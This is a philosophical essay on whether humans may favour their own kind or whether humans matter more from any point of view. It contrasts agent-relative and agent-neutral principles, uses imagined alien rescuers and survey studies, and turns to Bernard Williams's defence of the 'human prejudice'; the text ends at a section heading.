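# May humans favor humans, or do humans matter more? Agent-relative and agent-neutral defenses of human priority

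## Two claims behind putting humans first

Human priority is the view that human interests should, at least sometimes, win over equal interests of non-humans. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly in animal ethics, where the usual question is whether the view is anything more than a prejudice. Some defenders think that humans may, or should, favor their own kind, while others think that humans matter more, whoever is judging. The two positions are easy to confuse because they nearly always lead to the same choice when a human is choosing. They differ on what a non-human moral agent, such as an imagined alien that can recognize and act on moral reasons, would have reason to do for humanity.

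Suppose a human rescuer has one dose of painkiller and finds two victims in agony, a man the rescuer has never met and an octopus. The drug would work equally well on either. The pain is as bad for the octopus as for the man, and neither will have worse after-effects. The rescuer gives the drug to the man.

Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, also pairs a human with an octopus, and counts two interests as equal when they make the same difference to the welfare of the beings who have them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare welfare across such different creatures. Lee replies that without some such comparison, nobody could say what it means to favor a human interest over an equal one. That seems right, but Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, suspects that human and animal interests are often too different to be called equal in any clear sense. If so, few cases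 are as clear as the rescuer's.

The rescuer might explain saving the man by saying, "He is one of us, and I may save my own kind." This reason is based on the rescuer's relationship to the man, and it is close to Bernard Williams's view that humans matter more to us. The rescuer can give it and still accept that the octopus's pain is just as bad as the man's. Similarly, a mother who pulls her own child out of the water first need not think that another child's drowning matters less.

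Or the rescuer might answer, "He is human, and a human's pain matters more." This claim compares the man with the octopus and doesn't depend on who the rescuer is, so if it is true, it was true before any human came to help.

Both claims appear in the literature as accounts of a single view. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet (2024) lists Alan Holland's formula, on which humans are "morally entitled to prefer the interests of fellow humans", next to James Rachels's, on which the interests of one species "count for more". Jaquet groups them because neither builds in a particular justification. That is fair for Jaquet's purpose, but the first formula is about what humans are entitled to prefer, while the second is about how much weight certain interests have.

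### Speciesism and equal consideration

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" at the start of the 1970s, modeling it on "racism", and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In that book, Singer called it a "prejudice or attitude of bias" toward one's own species. *Speciesism and Speciescentrism* (Albersmeier 2021) points out that by 1990 Singer was also describing it more neutrally, as the view that species membership is in itself a reason to give some interests more weight.

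Speciesism here means giving more weight to some interests because of the species of the one who has them, whether or not that is justified. Hopster and Lee both define the word descriptively, and the neutral sense is more useful for asking whether any defense of human priority succeeds, because a definition that included "unjustified" would rule out every defense in advance. But Albersmeier argues that removing the condemnation from "speciesism" does the same harm as removing it from "racism", and proposes "speciescentrism" for the neutral idea. Fjellstrom (2002), in *Specifying Speciesism*, objects to Holland's non-condemning use on similar grounds, arguing that nobody who favored their own race in some mild and defensible way would choose to call themselves a racist. These are good points about the word, but they don't affect whether the rescuer had a good reason.

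The definitions also differ on which species is favored, though this gets less attention. Singer's early wording refers to one's *own* species, while Lee's refers to humans. An octopus that favored octopuses would be a speciesist only by Singer's wording, while an alien that put humans above everyone, including its own kind, would be one only by Lee's. The rescuer fits both because he is a human favoring humans, so the difference is easy to miss in a human example.

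Singer's case against speciesism rests on the principle of equal consideration, which gives like interests like weight, whoever has them. The principle does not demand equal treatment. In Hopster's example of a famine, a starving person and a starving animal share an interest in not suffering but need different food. The principle also permits the rescuer's act itself, because with equal pains on both sides an impartial rescuer could toss a coin and the man might win. It does rule out treating his species as the reason. If the octopus's pain is slightly worse, equal consideration favors the octopus, and a rescuer who still picks the man because he is human violates the principle.

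Lee mentions two ways of rejecting equal consideration that have nothing to do with species. Someone may think that deserved suffering matters less than undeserved suffering, or that a benefit matters more when it goes to the worse off. A philosopher can therefore reject equal consideration and still have no argument for saving the man.

Whether the principle rules out both of the rescuer's answers depends on its wording. In Lee's version, the equal interests of any two beings that can fare well or badly *matter* equally. This flatly contradicts "a human's pain matters more", but it does not obviously contradict "I may save my own kind", because the tie between rescuer and man could add a reason, or a freedom, that does not come from the pains themselves. Hopster words the principle as an instruction to *give* equal weight to like interests when deciding, which rules out both answers. Singer's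 own statements are mostly instructions of this sort, so an opponent can either deny that the interests matter equally, or grant that they do and deny that every agent has to weigh them equally.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Philosophers use two technical terms for the difference between the rescuer's answers. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) applies them first to whole moral theories, calling a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. His example is coercion. If reducing coercion is a common aim, a person who could prevent five acts of coercion by committing one has a case for committing it. Under most people's morality, my aim is that I do not coerce anyone, yours is that you do not, and it would be wrong for me to coerce someone even to reduce the total.

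Parfit classifies an individual reason by whether it is also a reason for other agents. A reason to relieve someone's suffering is agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone who could relieve it. An agent-relative reason may not be a reason for other agents. Parfit says "may" because two people can have the same friend, and then each has a reason to help that friend.

Thomas Nagel instead classifies a reason by how it would be stated in general terms. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he calls a reason agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person who has it", and agent-neutral if it does not. The encyclopedia's example is a phone call that cheers up a friend, which could be made for either kind of reason. If the reason is that the call will make *someone* happy, it is agent-neutral,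 and the caller would have as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If the reason is that the call will make the caller's *own friend* happy, it is agent-relative.

An agent-neutral reason gives every agent the same aim, such as ending human suffering. An agent-relative reason can only be stated by referring to the agent who has it, such as a reason to help one's own child or one's own kind.

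Calling a reason "agent-relative" does not mean that it is subjective or selfish, as Nagel stresses in the lectures on objectivity in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). If an event would be good for Jones and bad for Smith, Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has a reason to want it not to happen, and anyone can see that both reasons are real. But accepting that people have agent-relative reasons of some sort commits a person to wanting something only when those reasons apply to that person's own case. An alien could therefore sincerely agree that humans may save their own kind without gaining any aim that concerns humans.

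Nagel's lectures also give a reason to think that the octopus has some claim on the rescuer. Anyone has a reason to want a headache to stop, Nagel argues, while hardly anyone but a would-be pianist has a reason to care about the pianist's practicing. Nagel then imagines a burn patient who understands why his own pain calls for an analgesic but cannot see why his neighbor's pain should concern him. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbor's pain is just as awful. The argument is about people, but it depends on what pain is like, not on who has it, so it seems to extend to any creature that feels pain in the same way. If it does, the rescuer starts with two equally strong agent-neutral reasons, one on each side. Putting the man first then requires something more, which could be an agent-relative reason that comes from being human oneself or a ground for thinking that his pain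 counts for more from everyone's point of view.

Philosophers still dispute the exact definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit's test and Nagel's pick out the same reasons if every reason is a reason to promote some outcome, which not everyone accepts. Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* offers a reformulation, and Korsgaard's *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) attacks the distinction itself. Clear cases are enough to distinguish the rescuer's two answers. Any good definition must count an egoist's reason to look after themselves as agent-relative and a utilitarian's reason to increase happiness anywhere as agent-neutral.

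### Permissions and requirements

The rescuer said "may", which expresses a permission to favor humans. A requirement would make it wrong not to favor them. A rescuer who gave the dose to the octopus would therefore have failed in a duty if humans are required to favor humans, but would have done nothing wrong if they are merely permitted to.

Some agent-relative reasons limit what morality can demand. Nagel's pianist, for example, may spend an evening practicing even though a stranger could use the help. Other agent-relative reasons limit what morality allows. In another of Nagel's examples, a driver whose friends are badly hurt in a crash could get the keys to a car by twisting a small child's arm. It seems that the driver should not do this, even though a twisted arm is a far smaller evil than the friends not getting to a hospital.

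Common sense leans toward requiring us to favor our own families. According to *Deontological ethics* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I am required to care for my family, and you for yours. As Parfit describes it, this requirement has limits. A parent ought to save their child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater one, but ought not to spare the child a cut or bruise when a stranger's life is at stake. Lecture notes on Nagel from MIT OpenCourseWare, however, leave open whether we are required or only permitted to put our own children's well-being first. If that is unsettled for parents, a requirement to favor strangers because they are human needs a good deal of argument. Holland, who speaks of entitlement, claims only that we are permitted to favor humans.

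If a human's pain matters more, a rescuer is usually required to treat the man, since giving the dose to the octopus would leave the weightier pain untreated. But under a moral theory that leaves people room for their own projects, a rescuer who has devoted a lifetime to octopuses might be excused for treating the octopus, even though the man's pain matters more.

A permission also only removes an objection to what the agent already wanted to do, and does not by itself give the agent a reason to do it. If a rescuer felt nothing for the man, learning that favoring him is allowed would give the rescuer no reason to favor him.

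### Three things "a reason to protect humanity" can mean

An alien pilot could save a week of travel by flying low over an inhabited island, but doing so would kill everyone there. The claim that the pilot has a reason to protect humanity might mean any of the following.

- The pilot has *some reason to protect humans*. The islanders' deaths count against the low route. They might count for little, and the week saved might still win.
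- The pilot has *a reason strong enough to outweigh ordinary gains*. Saving a week is not enough to justify the deaths, and neither is profit or convenience.
- The pilot has *a reason to put humans ahead of others in a conflict*. Say the ship is failing and must pass over one of two islands, one with a thousand humans on it and the other with a thousand non-humans who have just as much to lose. The pilot should spare the humans.

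Only the last of these is human priority. An alien who accepted Singer's principle would have a reason to protect the islanders, and a strong one, because a thousand deaths far outweigh a week of travel when like interests count equally. But the alien would be indifferent between the two islands. Another pilot might rank humans above the non-humans and both below a shorter journey. That pilot would put humans first whenever the two groups conflict, but would still kill them to save a week. So an argument for either human priority or human safety need not support the other. A permission to favor humans, even if it somehow extended to the alien, would supply none of the three.

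Putting humans first in a conflict also comes in degrees. Rachels, whose terms Fjellstrom discusses, calls speciesism mild when it prefers the human only where the interests are comparable, such as when either a human or a non-human must suffer the same amount of pain. It is radical when it puts even fairly trivial human interests above the vital interests of non-humans. Fjellstrom finds the line between them blurry, since "trivial" and "vital" might be moral terms or merely biological ones. The extremes are still clearly different, because a rescuer who spares a man rather than an octopus the same pain need not be willing to let the octopus die to spare the man a bruise.

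## Testing a defense by changing who acts

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) begins with a rescuer who saves a cat from a burning building instead of a human who would have been just as easy to save. Caviola and colleagues expect most people to find this choice unintelligible. Perhaps it is, but that reaction doesn't show whether people think a human's life matters more, whoever is judging, or only that humans ought to look after one another.

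Caviola and colleagues point out that animals can't reason about right and wrong, so a human makes every real choice between a human and an animal. Imagining a rescuer of another species can therefore help show which view someone holds.

### Five principles

Suppose that two beings are in danger, that a rescuer can help only one of them, and that both have equally much to lose. A defender of human priority might have any of these principles in mind:

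1. Every agent has more reason to help a human than to help a non-human.
2. Every agent has more reason to help its own kind than to help outsiders.
3. Every human has more reason to help a human than to help a non-human. (This leaves open what reasons other agents have.)
4. Every agent may favor its own kind, and does nothing wrong by choosing not to.
5. No agent may itself kill a human.

The claim that "a human's pain matters more" leads to principle 1. "He is one of us, and I may save my own kind" leads most directly to principle 4, although people who say this often mean something stronger, such as principle 2 or 3. Principle 5 is on the list because it would protect humans from every agent, including those with no tie to humans, though it is not about whom to help.

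A human who has to choose between saving a human and saving an alien should save the human under all three principles: under principle 1 because humans come first for everyone, under principle 2 because the victim is one of the rescuer's own kind, and under principle 3 because the rescuer is human. The three principles give different answers about whom to save only when the rescuer is an alien.

| Principle | A human chooses between a human and an alien | An alien chooses between its own kind and a human | An alien chooses between a human and a third species |
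|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone has more reason to help humans | Help the human | Help the human | Help the human |
| 2. Everyone has more reason to help their own kind | Help the human | Help its own kind | Nothing follows |
| 3. Humans have more reason to help humans | Help the human | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| 4. Everyone may favor their own kind | May favor the human | May favor its own kind | Nothing follows |
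| 5. No agent may itself kill a human | Nothing follows about whom to help, but the rescuer must not kill the human | The same | The same |

The case of an alien choosing between a human and a member of its own kind is a good but imperfect test. Someone could believe that humans matter more to everyone and still think the alien should save its own kind, because loyalty to one's kind matters even more. An alien choosing between a human and a stranger from a third species has no such loyalty to consider. If that alien should pick the human, the reason must be something about the human, and only principle 1 provides such a reason.

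Principle 2 leaves open how an agent should choose between two outsiders, so "nothing follows" does not mean "toss a coin." A philosopher who combined it with Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, for cases where neither victim is the agent's own kind, would tell the alien to toss a coin. Another philosopher might combine it with a weak version of principle 1, so that being human adds some weight to a victim's claim and being the rescuer's own kind adds further weight. A human rescuer would then have two reasons to save the human, while an alien choosing between a human and a member of its own kind would have one reason to save each.

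Principle 3 seems unfinished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak and nearly uncontroversial sense in which reasons are universal: anyone who thinks one agent has a reason must think the same of any other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. So if humans have more reason to help humans because they share some tie, aliens who share the same sort of tie have more reason to help each other, and principle 3 turns into principle 2. If the explanation is instead that humans have special worth, it is hard to see why only humans should respond to it, and principle 3 turns into principle 1. A defender of principle 3 alone needs to find something about the human situation that no alien could share.

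"Kind" here means species, but biologists can divide species very finely. Hopster mentions the Sumatran and the Tapanuli orangutan, which biologists separate mainly on genetic grounds and which hardly differ in morally relevant ways. If principle 2 is about biological species, a Tapanuli orangutan that could act on moral reasons would have more reason to save another Tapanuli than a Sumatran. That seems arbitrary, so a defender of principle 2 probably has some other group in mind and should say which.

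### The form of a principle and its scope

Principles 2 and 4 both refer to the agent's own kind, and neither gives an alien any reason to help a human. But an agent-relative principle can give outsiders a reason to protect humans. Principle 5 is agent-relative on the most influential formal test, and it applies to aliens as much as to humans.

The philosophers David McNaughton and Piers Rawling proposed the test in *Agent-relativity and the doing-happening distinction* (1991). Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, restates it before criticizing it. To apply the test, one first rewrites a moral rule in the form

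(x)(x must ensure that […])

Here "(x)" means "for every agent x," and the brackets contain what the agent must ensure. The rule is agent-relative if x has to appear again inside the brackets, and agent-neutral otherwise.

Two of Hammerton's sample rules show the difference. "Each agent must care for her children" becomes "x must ensure that [x cares for x's children]," and x can't be removed from the brackets. "Each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents" becomes "x must ensure that [parents care for their children]," with no x in the brackets. The rules conflict if a mother could get several other parents to look after their children by neglecting her own. The test is whether x *has* to appear in the brackets, because an unnecessary x can always be added. For example, "x must ensure that [x ensures that parents care for their children]" just restates the neutral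 rule in more words.

If principles 1, 2 and 5 are recast as strict requirements, they come out like this:

- Principle 1: (x)(x must ensure that [humans get help first])
- Principle 2: (x)(x must ensure that [x helps x's own kind first])
- Principle 5: (x)(x must ensure that [x does not kill a human])

Principle 1 is agent-neutral even though it singles out one species. A principle can be agent-neutral without being impartial. For example, Hammerton's list includes the rule that each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. This rule is agent-neutral because it gives every agent the same aim, even if that aim is unfair to everyone except the Supreme Leader.

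Principle 5 is agent-relative in the same way as the ban on coercion in Parfit's example. Its agent-neutral counterpart would require every agent to minimize the killing of humans. If an alien could stop five shipmates from each killing a human only by killing a sixth human itself, the neutral rule would require it to kill the sixth human, and principle 5 would forbid it.

But both rules begin with "for every agent x," and the alien is one of those agents. So principle 5 forbids the alien pilot from taking the deadly low route over the island, just as it would forbid a human pilot. In their chapter *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling say that agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons both "apply to us all." Even egoism, their agent-relative example, applies to everyone.

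A principle's *form* is whether it refers back to the agent, and its *scope* is the set of agents it applies to. The form doesn't determine the scope. Principle 3 applies only to humans, so its scope is narrow, but its form is hard to classify. If "if x is human" goes in front of the brackets, they contain only "humans get help first," and the principle looks neutral. If the condition goes inside the brackets, x appears there and the principle looks relative. By Parfit's test it is relative, since a human's reason to help humans need not be a reason for anyone else. Whichever label is right, principle 3 gives the alien no reason to help.

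Philosophers can dispute whether Principle 5 is agent-relative, but its scope is clear. Most classify prohibitions like it as agent-relative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view close to an orthodoxy. But under the encyclopedia's own version of the distinction, a similar principle, that an action's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it, counts as agent-neutral. The reason doesn't mention the agent, so it is neutral even though the principle gives nobody a reason to reduce the total number of assaults. By the same reasoning, "it would kill a human" is an agent-neutral reason not to do something. Two philosophers could disagree about this classification and still agree completely about what the alien pilot must not do.

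Hammerton objects to the test on different grounds, arguing that "must not" and "must ensure that one does not" are not equivalent. Suppose an assassin fires at a president, who survives because he happens to turn his head at the right moment. The assassin has not killed the president, but he did not ensure that he wouldn't. Rules about minimizing are also hard to restate with "ensure." A superhero who always prevents as many killings as he can is minimizing killing, but he can't ensure that nobody is killed when two villains strike in different places at once. Hammerton therefore allows other verbs in place of "ensure." Principle 5 then becomes "x must act such that [x does not kill a human]," which still has an x in the brackets and is still agent-relative.

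The assassin case also shows that principle 5 requires little. An alien that shoots at a human and misses has complied with it, and so has an alien that watches a human drown. A serious prohibition would need to cover attempts and reckless risks, and even then it would not require rescues.

Principle 5 does not amount to human priority either, because it is compatible with an equally strict prohibition on killing aliens or octopuses. If both prohibitions hold, together they give the pilot of the failing ship no reason to prefer either island.

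The formal test covers only requirements, so permissions need separate treatment. *Deontology* notes that a permission not to do the most good need not mention the agent, although the usual rationale for it does, which is that each of us may give special weight to our own interests. Principle 4 is narrower and does mention the agent's own kind. A general permission of the sort McNaughton and Rawling describe would let an alien favor humans if it liked them.

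### What puts an alien within the scope of a principle

A defense of human priority can easily claim more than its argument supports. If its principle begins with "every agent," the argument for that principle must apply to every agent too.

*On Defending Deontology* (McNaughton and Rawling, 1998) distinguishes two sorts of duty. Some come from special relationships, such as those of parent to child, promiser to promisee or debtor to lender, and I owe them only to the people I have those relationships with. Others are *constraints*, such as the ban on torture, which protect everyone, "whether I have a relationship with them or not." Principle 5 is a constraint, so if it is true, the alien can't excuse a killing by saying that humans aren't its relatives.

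But McNaughton and Rawling also suggest that constraints might rest on a moral relationship that already connects all of us. They describe it as our common humanity, as our being fellow legislators in the kingdom of ends (Kant's idea of a community of rational beings who make the moral law together), or as our being children of God. Each description is supposed to cover every human, so the choice among them matters much more when the agent is an alien. A rational alien is not human but might well be a fellow legislator, and whether it is a child of God is a theological question. So a philosopher who bases the ban on killing humans on common humanity has shown at most that *humans* may not kill humans. For the ban to bind the alien too, the philosopher needs a basis that the alien shares, or an argument that humans have a claim against everyone.

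The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a principle might bind every agent even if some agents could reject it without being irrational. An alien that saw nothing wrong with killing humans might then be mistaken about morality without having reasoned badly. A defender of human priority therefore has to show that the alien has a reason to protect humans. If the defender also claims that clear thinking would lead the alien to recognize this reason, that claim needs a separate argument.

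An agent-relative reason also doesn't have to depend on what the agent wants. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent could have a reason to do what its own culture requires without caring about that culture. Similarly, principle 2 could be true of an alien that felt no loyalty to other aliens.

### Experiments with non-human rescuers

Caviola and colleagues ran this sort of test on ordinary people in six online studies with 2,217 participants. They distinguish *species-relativism*, the view that all individuals should prioritize their own species, from *species-absolutism*, the view that humans are more valuable simply because they are human, so even non-humans should put humans ahead of their own species. Species-relativism corresponds closely to principle 2 and species-absolutism to principle 1, though principle 1 leaves open *why* everyone should help humans first. They compare species-relativism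 to an American who says "America first" and accepts that the French may say "France first," whereas species-absolutism is more like American exceptionalism.

In their earlier studies, participants said what they themselves should do, so the rescuer was always human. In one study, about 85% put humans ahead of monkeys, and between 55% and 60% put humans ahead of an imagined alien species. These figures show that many people favor humans but can't distinguish principle 1 from principles 2 and 3.

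In Study 3a, some participants read about a human rescuer and others about a chimpanzee rescuer. In both versions, scientists were studying unusually clever chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability. Both groups had a basic sense of right and wrong. An accident trapped some members of each group inside the facility, and only the rescuer could get food to them. Participants then said which group the rescuer should feed, from an ethical perspective.

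Of the 394 people in the final sample, 79% of those who read about a human rescuer said that the human should feed the humans, and 60% of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said that the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. If everyone had accepted principle 1, nobody would have said that the chimpanzee should feed its own kind, and if everyone had accepted principle 2, the two percentages should have been about the same.

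The 60% result is fragile, however, because participants had to pick a side. Caviola and colleagues asked again on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint of 4 meant that both actions were equally right. The average answer for the human rescuer still clearly favored the humans, but the average answer about what the chimpanzee should do was 3.85, which is statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint.

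Another difficulty is that people may think less of chimpanzees in particular, rather than more of humans. Study 3b avoids this problem by using two imagined alien species, the Atlans and the Bredlans, and describing everyone involved as having equally advanced minds. The rescuer was human in half of the conditions and Atlan in the other half, and each of the 214 participants judged three choices for only one of these rescuers.

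| Rescuer | Choice | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan | Human or Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The bottom two rows are the most useful because the victims are the same and only the rescuer changes. 48% of participants said a human rescuer should save a human over a Bredlan, while 18% said an Atlan rescuer should. Most of the support for saving the human therefore disappeared when the rescuer wasn't human, as one would expect if people were mainly thinking of principle 2 or 3.

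The case of the Atlan with no kin at stake is also the cleanest test of principle 1. Of the about 110 people who judged it, roughly 20 chose the human, 11 chose the Bredlan, and 79 said to flip a coin. The average answer leaned toward the human by a small but statistically significant amount, so some participants seem to accept principle 1, though they are a minority, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge.

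The averages fit a mixed view. On the study's scale, 4 meant a coin flip, so an average's distance from 4 shows how far a group leaned toward one victim. Suppose being human adds *h* to a victim's claim, whoever the rescuer is, and being the rescuer's own kind adds *k*. A human choosing between a human and an Atlan should then lean toward the human by *k* + *h*, and an Atlan should lean toward the Atlan by *k* − *h*. The actual leans were 1.15 and 0.53, which makes *k* about 0.84 and *h* about 0.31.

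Other cases provide a check on these values. An Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan should lean toward the human by *h* alone, and the actual lean was 0.26. An Atlan choosing between an Atlan and a Bredlan should lean toward its own kind by *k*, and the actual lean was 0.76. This rough calculation from published averages suggests that shared species counted for nearly three times as much as being human, although a rating scale doesn't measure the weight of a reason. Since 72% said that the Atlan with no kin at stake should flip a coin, it is more likely that a few people believed in *h* strongly than that everyone believed in it a little.

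Caviola and colleagues expected religious participants to be more likely to say that humans come first for everyone, because some religions give humans a special place in the universe. They found no significant association.

The 249 participants in Study 4 said whether they should help a human instead of an Atlan or a monkey, or whether they should actively harm the Atlan or the monkey to help a human. When choosing whom to help, about 63% put the human ahead of the Atlan and 82% ahead of the monkey. Fewer were willing to do harm for the human's sake, with 35% willing to harm the Atlan and 57% the monkey.

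None of the five principles predicts that people will treat monkeys worse than aliens. Participants rated the two species as about equally intelligent and similar to humans, but they thought of the monkeys much more as *animals*. Caviola and colleagues suspect a specific bias against animals, but they call the evidence for it exploratory. If they are right, this bias may explain part of the gap between 79% and 60% in the chimpanzee study.

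Study 4 varied the victim but kept the agent human, so it can't show what people think an alien may do to a human. It doesn't test principle 5 either, since nobody in it considers harming a human. A real test would involve asking people whether an Atlan may kill one human to save several others, and whether a human may do the same. If people answered "no" in both cases, that would suggest they think the ban on killing humans applies to everyone.

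### What the answers can show about the principles

The experiments are most useful for working out what a common intuition supports. In the alien study, most people did not think that an outsider with no kin at stake should put humans first. Their preference for humans when a human is choosing is therefore weak evidence even that they *believe* principle 1. This weakens the argument that principle 1 is supported by the fact that nearly everyone puts humans first.

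Hopster warns that a survey can misclassify people as speciesists when they accept equal consideration but think that humans have different interests from other creatures. The participants in Study 3b read that the victims had equally advanced minds, but not that they had the same amount to lose. Some may therefore have favored the human because they assumed the human would lose more, not because they ranked humans higher. That could explain why 18% told the Atlan to save the human. It can't explain why the figure was higher, at 48%, for a human rescuer, because what a victim stands to lose doesn't depend on who the rescuer is.

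The coin flips are harder to interpret. Someone who accepts principle 4 thinks that the Atlan may save its own kind but doesn't have to. That person might well choose the coin when asked which victim the Atlan *should* prioritize, but so would someone who thinks that favoring one's own kind is wrong. The 46% who chose the coin when an Atlan had to decide between an Atlan and a human could include many people with each view. Telling them apart would have required a further question about whether saving the Atlan would be wrong.

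Each participant judged either a human rescuer or a non-human one, so comparing the groups can't show how many people would give both answers that principle 2 calls for. The participants were all Americans recruited online, and Caviola and colleagues accept that some may have given the answers they thought sounded best. In the chimpanzee study, more than a fifth of the original participants failed an attention or comprehension check. Some thought, for example, that the question was whether humans or chimpanzees are more moral. The pattern was the same when the analysis included the participants who failed.

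Hopster adds that surveys tend to capture people's first reactions, especially when they force a choice, and that few people outside philosophy have thought about these principles. The chimpanzee study supports the worry about forced choices, since the majority for the chimpanzee's own kind faded once people could choose a middle option. Hopster recommends adding discussion and reflection to surveys. That seems particularly important for principle 1, because Caviola and colleagues think the tendency to rank humans higher for everyone may be mostly implicit, and that most people might reject it if someone pointed it out.

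None of this shows which principle is true. Principle 1 might be false even if 90% of participants had told the Atlan to save the human, and the small number who did so doesn't refute it. Hopster thinks such research is mainly useful indirectly, for judging how reliable an intuition is, and some philosophers argue that intuitions favoring humans are unreliable. Caviola and colleagues go further, writing in their conclusion that species-absolutism "clearly seems like a bias." Their data show that some people hold this view, but calling it a bias assumes that being human is not a good reason for extra weight, and defenders of principle 1 think it is.

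The test is also useful without a survey. Anyone who would save a human ahead of an alien can ask what an alien with no kin at stake should do. If they answer "toss a coin", they don't accept principle 1, even if they would have said that humans simply matter more. If they are sure that the alien should save the human, they accept more than loyalty to one's own kind, and need to explain what about humans gives the alien a reason to save one.

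### Two meanings of "species-relativism"

Caviola and colleagues use the term "species-relativism" for principle 2, but Hopster uses it for something quite different. Hopster's species-relativist believes that members of different species differ in morally relevant ways, which can justify considering their interests differently. In Hopster's example, humans usually suffer immensely when they lose a child, whereas green sea turtles live alone and don't look after their young. Someone can take this difference into account without favoring humans when the interests are alike.

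The two views have different implications when the rescuer is an alien instead of a human. Under principle 2, the alien and the human have different reasons, because each should put its own kind first. Under species-relativism in Hopster's sense, a human parent's grief gives anyone a reason to prevent the child's death, and an alien should take that reason as seriously as a human should. This kind of "relativism" is therefore compatible with agent-neutral reasons.

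Caviola and colleagues contrast species-relativism with the view that everyone should put humans first, whereas Hopster contrasts it with *species-egalitarianism*, the view that the differences between species are morally irrelevant and all living things, including plants, deserve equal consideration. Hopster counts Singer as a species-relativist because Singer thinks that death can be a greater loss for a being that is aware of its own existence over time. Singer is not a species-relativist in Caviola and colleagues' sense, since he denies that an agent should give extra weight to the interests of its own species.

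## Bernard Williams: humans matter more to us

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) sides with the rescuer who says "He is one of us." His essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) appeared after his death in the collection *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, calls the essay the most detailed and influential defense of the view that species membership matters morally. Williams thinks that people can put humans first without believing that humans matter more in an absolute sense, and that those who call this a prejudice have no better basis for their own view.

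### No point of view but ours

Williams begins with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that human beings had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch and his followers celebrated human excellence. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but believed their fall was a central concern of God's. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell kept the same assumption when he dwelt on how tiny and short-lived humanity is, because this still gives humanity a place, though a very low one, on a cosmic scale of importance.

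Williams thinks there is no test of cosmic significance for human activities to fail. In his view, our lives can be important or unimportant only to us, unless we one day meet other creatures whose opinion we could respect.

Williams argues that people who put humans first need only believe that "human beings are more important to us," not that humans have absolute importance, as some critics assume. This claim hardly depends on his views about the cosmos, so a reader who believes in absolute value could accept it. Even if all children mattered equally from a cosmic point of view, a mother could still save her own child first.

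But "more important to us" might only describe what people care about. Many people have cared more about their own race, and that gave them no good reason to favor it. Williams recognizes this and treats the demand for a reason as a separate objection.

### "It's a human being" as a reason

The critics say that "because she's human" is no more a reason to save someone than "because he's white" is a reason to give someone a job.

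Williams answers by looking at how racists and sexists have argued. Few of them thought that merely mentioning race or sex gave a reason. Some felt no need to explain why they discriminated, but when pressed, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weaker. These claims were false and self-serving, but they were at least the right kind of claim, since intelligence could be relevant to a job. By contrast, people who put humans first openly support human rights, and they usually stop at "it's a human being" without mentioning intelligence.

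Williams finds it hard to see what humans' complex languages, literatures and technologies that build on earlier ones have to do with eating pigs and not people. Someone who thinks they settle the matter seems to be saying that it is simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for pigs to live as pigs do. That claim relies on the idea of absolute importance, which Williams has already rejected. He adds that if evolutionary achievements are what count, insects have a strong claim, so it isn't clear that humans would come first.

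Williams admits that none of this yet shows that "it's a human being" is a *good* reason. A critic can say that the prejudice must be very deep if nobody can even produce an argument for it, and that humans get away with it because the only people who ask them to justify it are a few reformers, who are human too.

### The properties that critics prefer

Williams then asks what critics of the human prejudice would put in its place. He says that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send all the help we can without needing to know more about them. The critics want a more substantial property than being human, and they want to check each individual for it. On the question of killing, Singer appeals to self-awareness, rationality, autonomy and a moral sense, the properties that make someone a *person* in the philosophical sense. This view is called personism.

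The personist still has to explain why those properties matter if being human doesn't. One answer might be that we prize them and hate to see them frustrated, but we also give weight to being human. Another might be that the world is simply better for containing them. That answer brings back absolute importance, along with the flattering idea that the properties most of us have are being "cheered on by the universe." Williams had made much the same point on the University of Oregon's page for *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture with the essay's title, where he accuses his opponents of trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

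Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's essay at length but is careful about how much this part of it proves. He says Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams can only point out that this person's values have no firmer basis than his own. That is enough to answer a personist who calls the human prejudice uniquely irrational, but it gives someone who cares only about suffering no reason to start caring about species.

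Even the draw is open to dispute. Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist whose critique Grau discusses in detail, says that a personist can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* make a similar argument: saying that human lives are better because they contain complex cultures gives a reason, one that could also favor some animals over others, whereas saying that they are better because they are human does not. This seems right, though it leaves open a deeper disagreement. Williams would reply that we value culture because of the sort of creatures we are, but that explains where the judgment came from without showing that it is on a par with "because it's human." The deeper disagreement is over whether the badness of pain can be a reason for an agent whatever that agent cares about, which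 Williams denied in his work on internal reasons.

### The ideal observer

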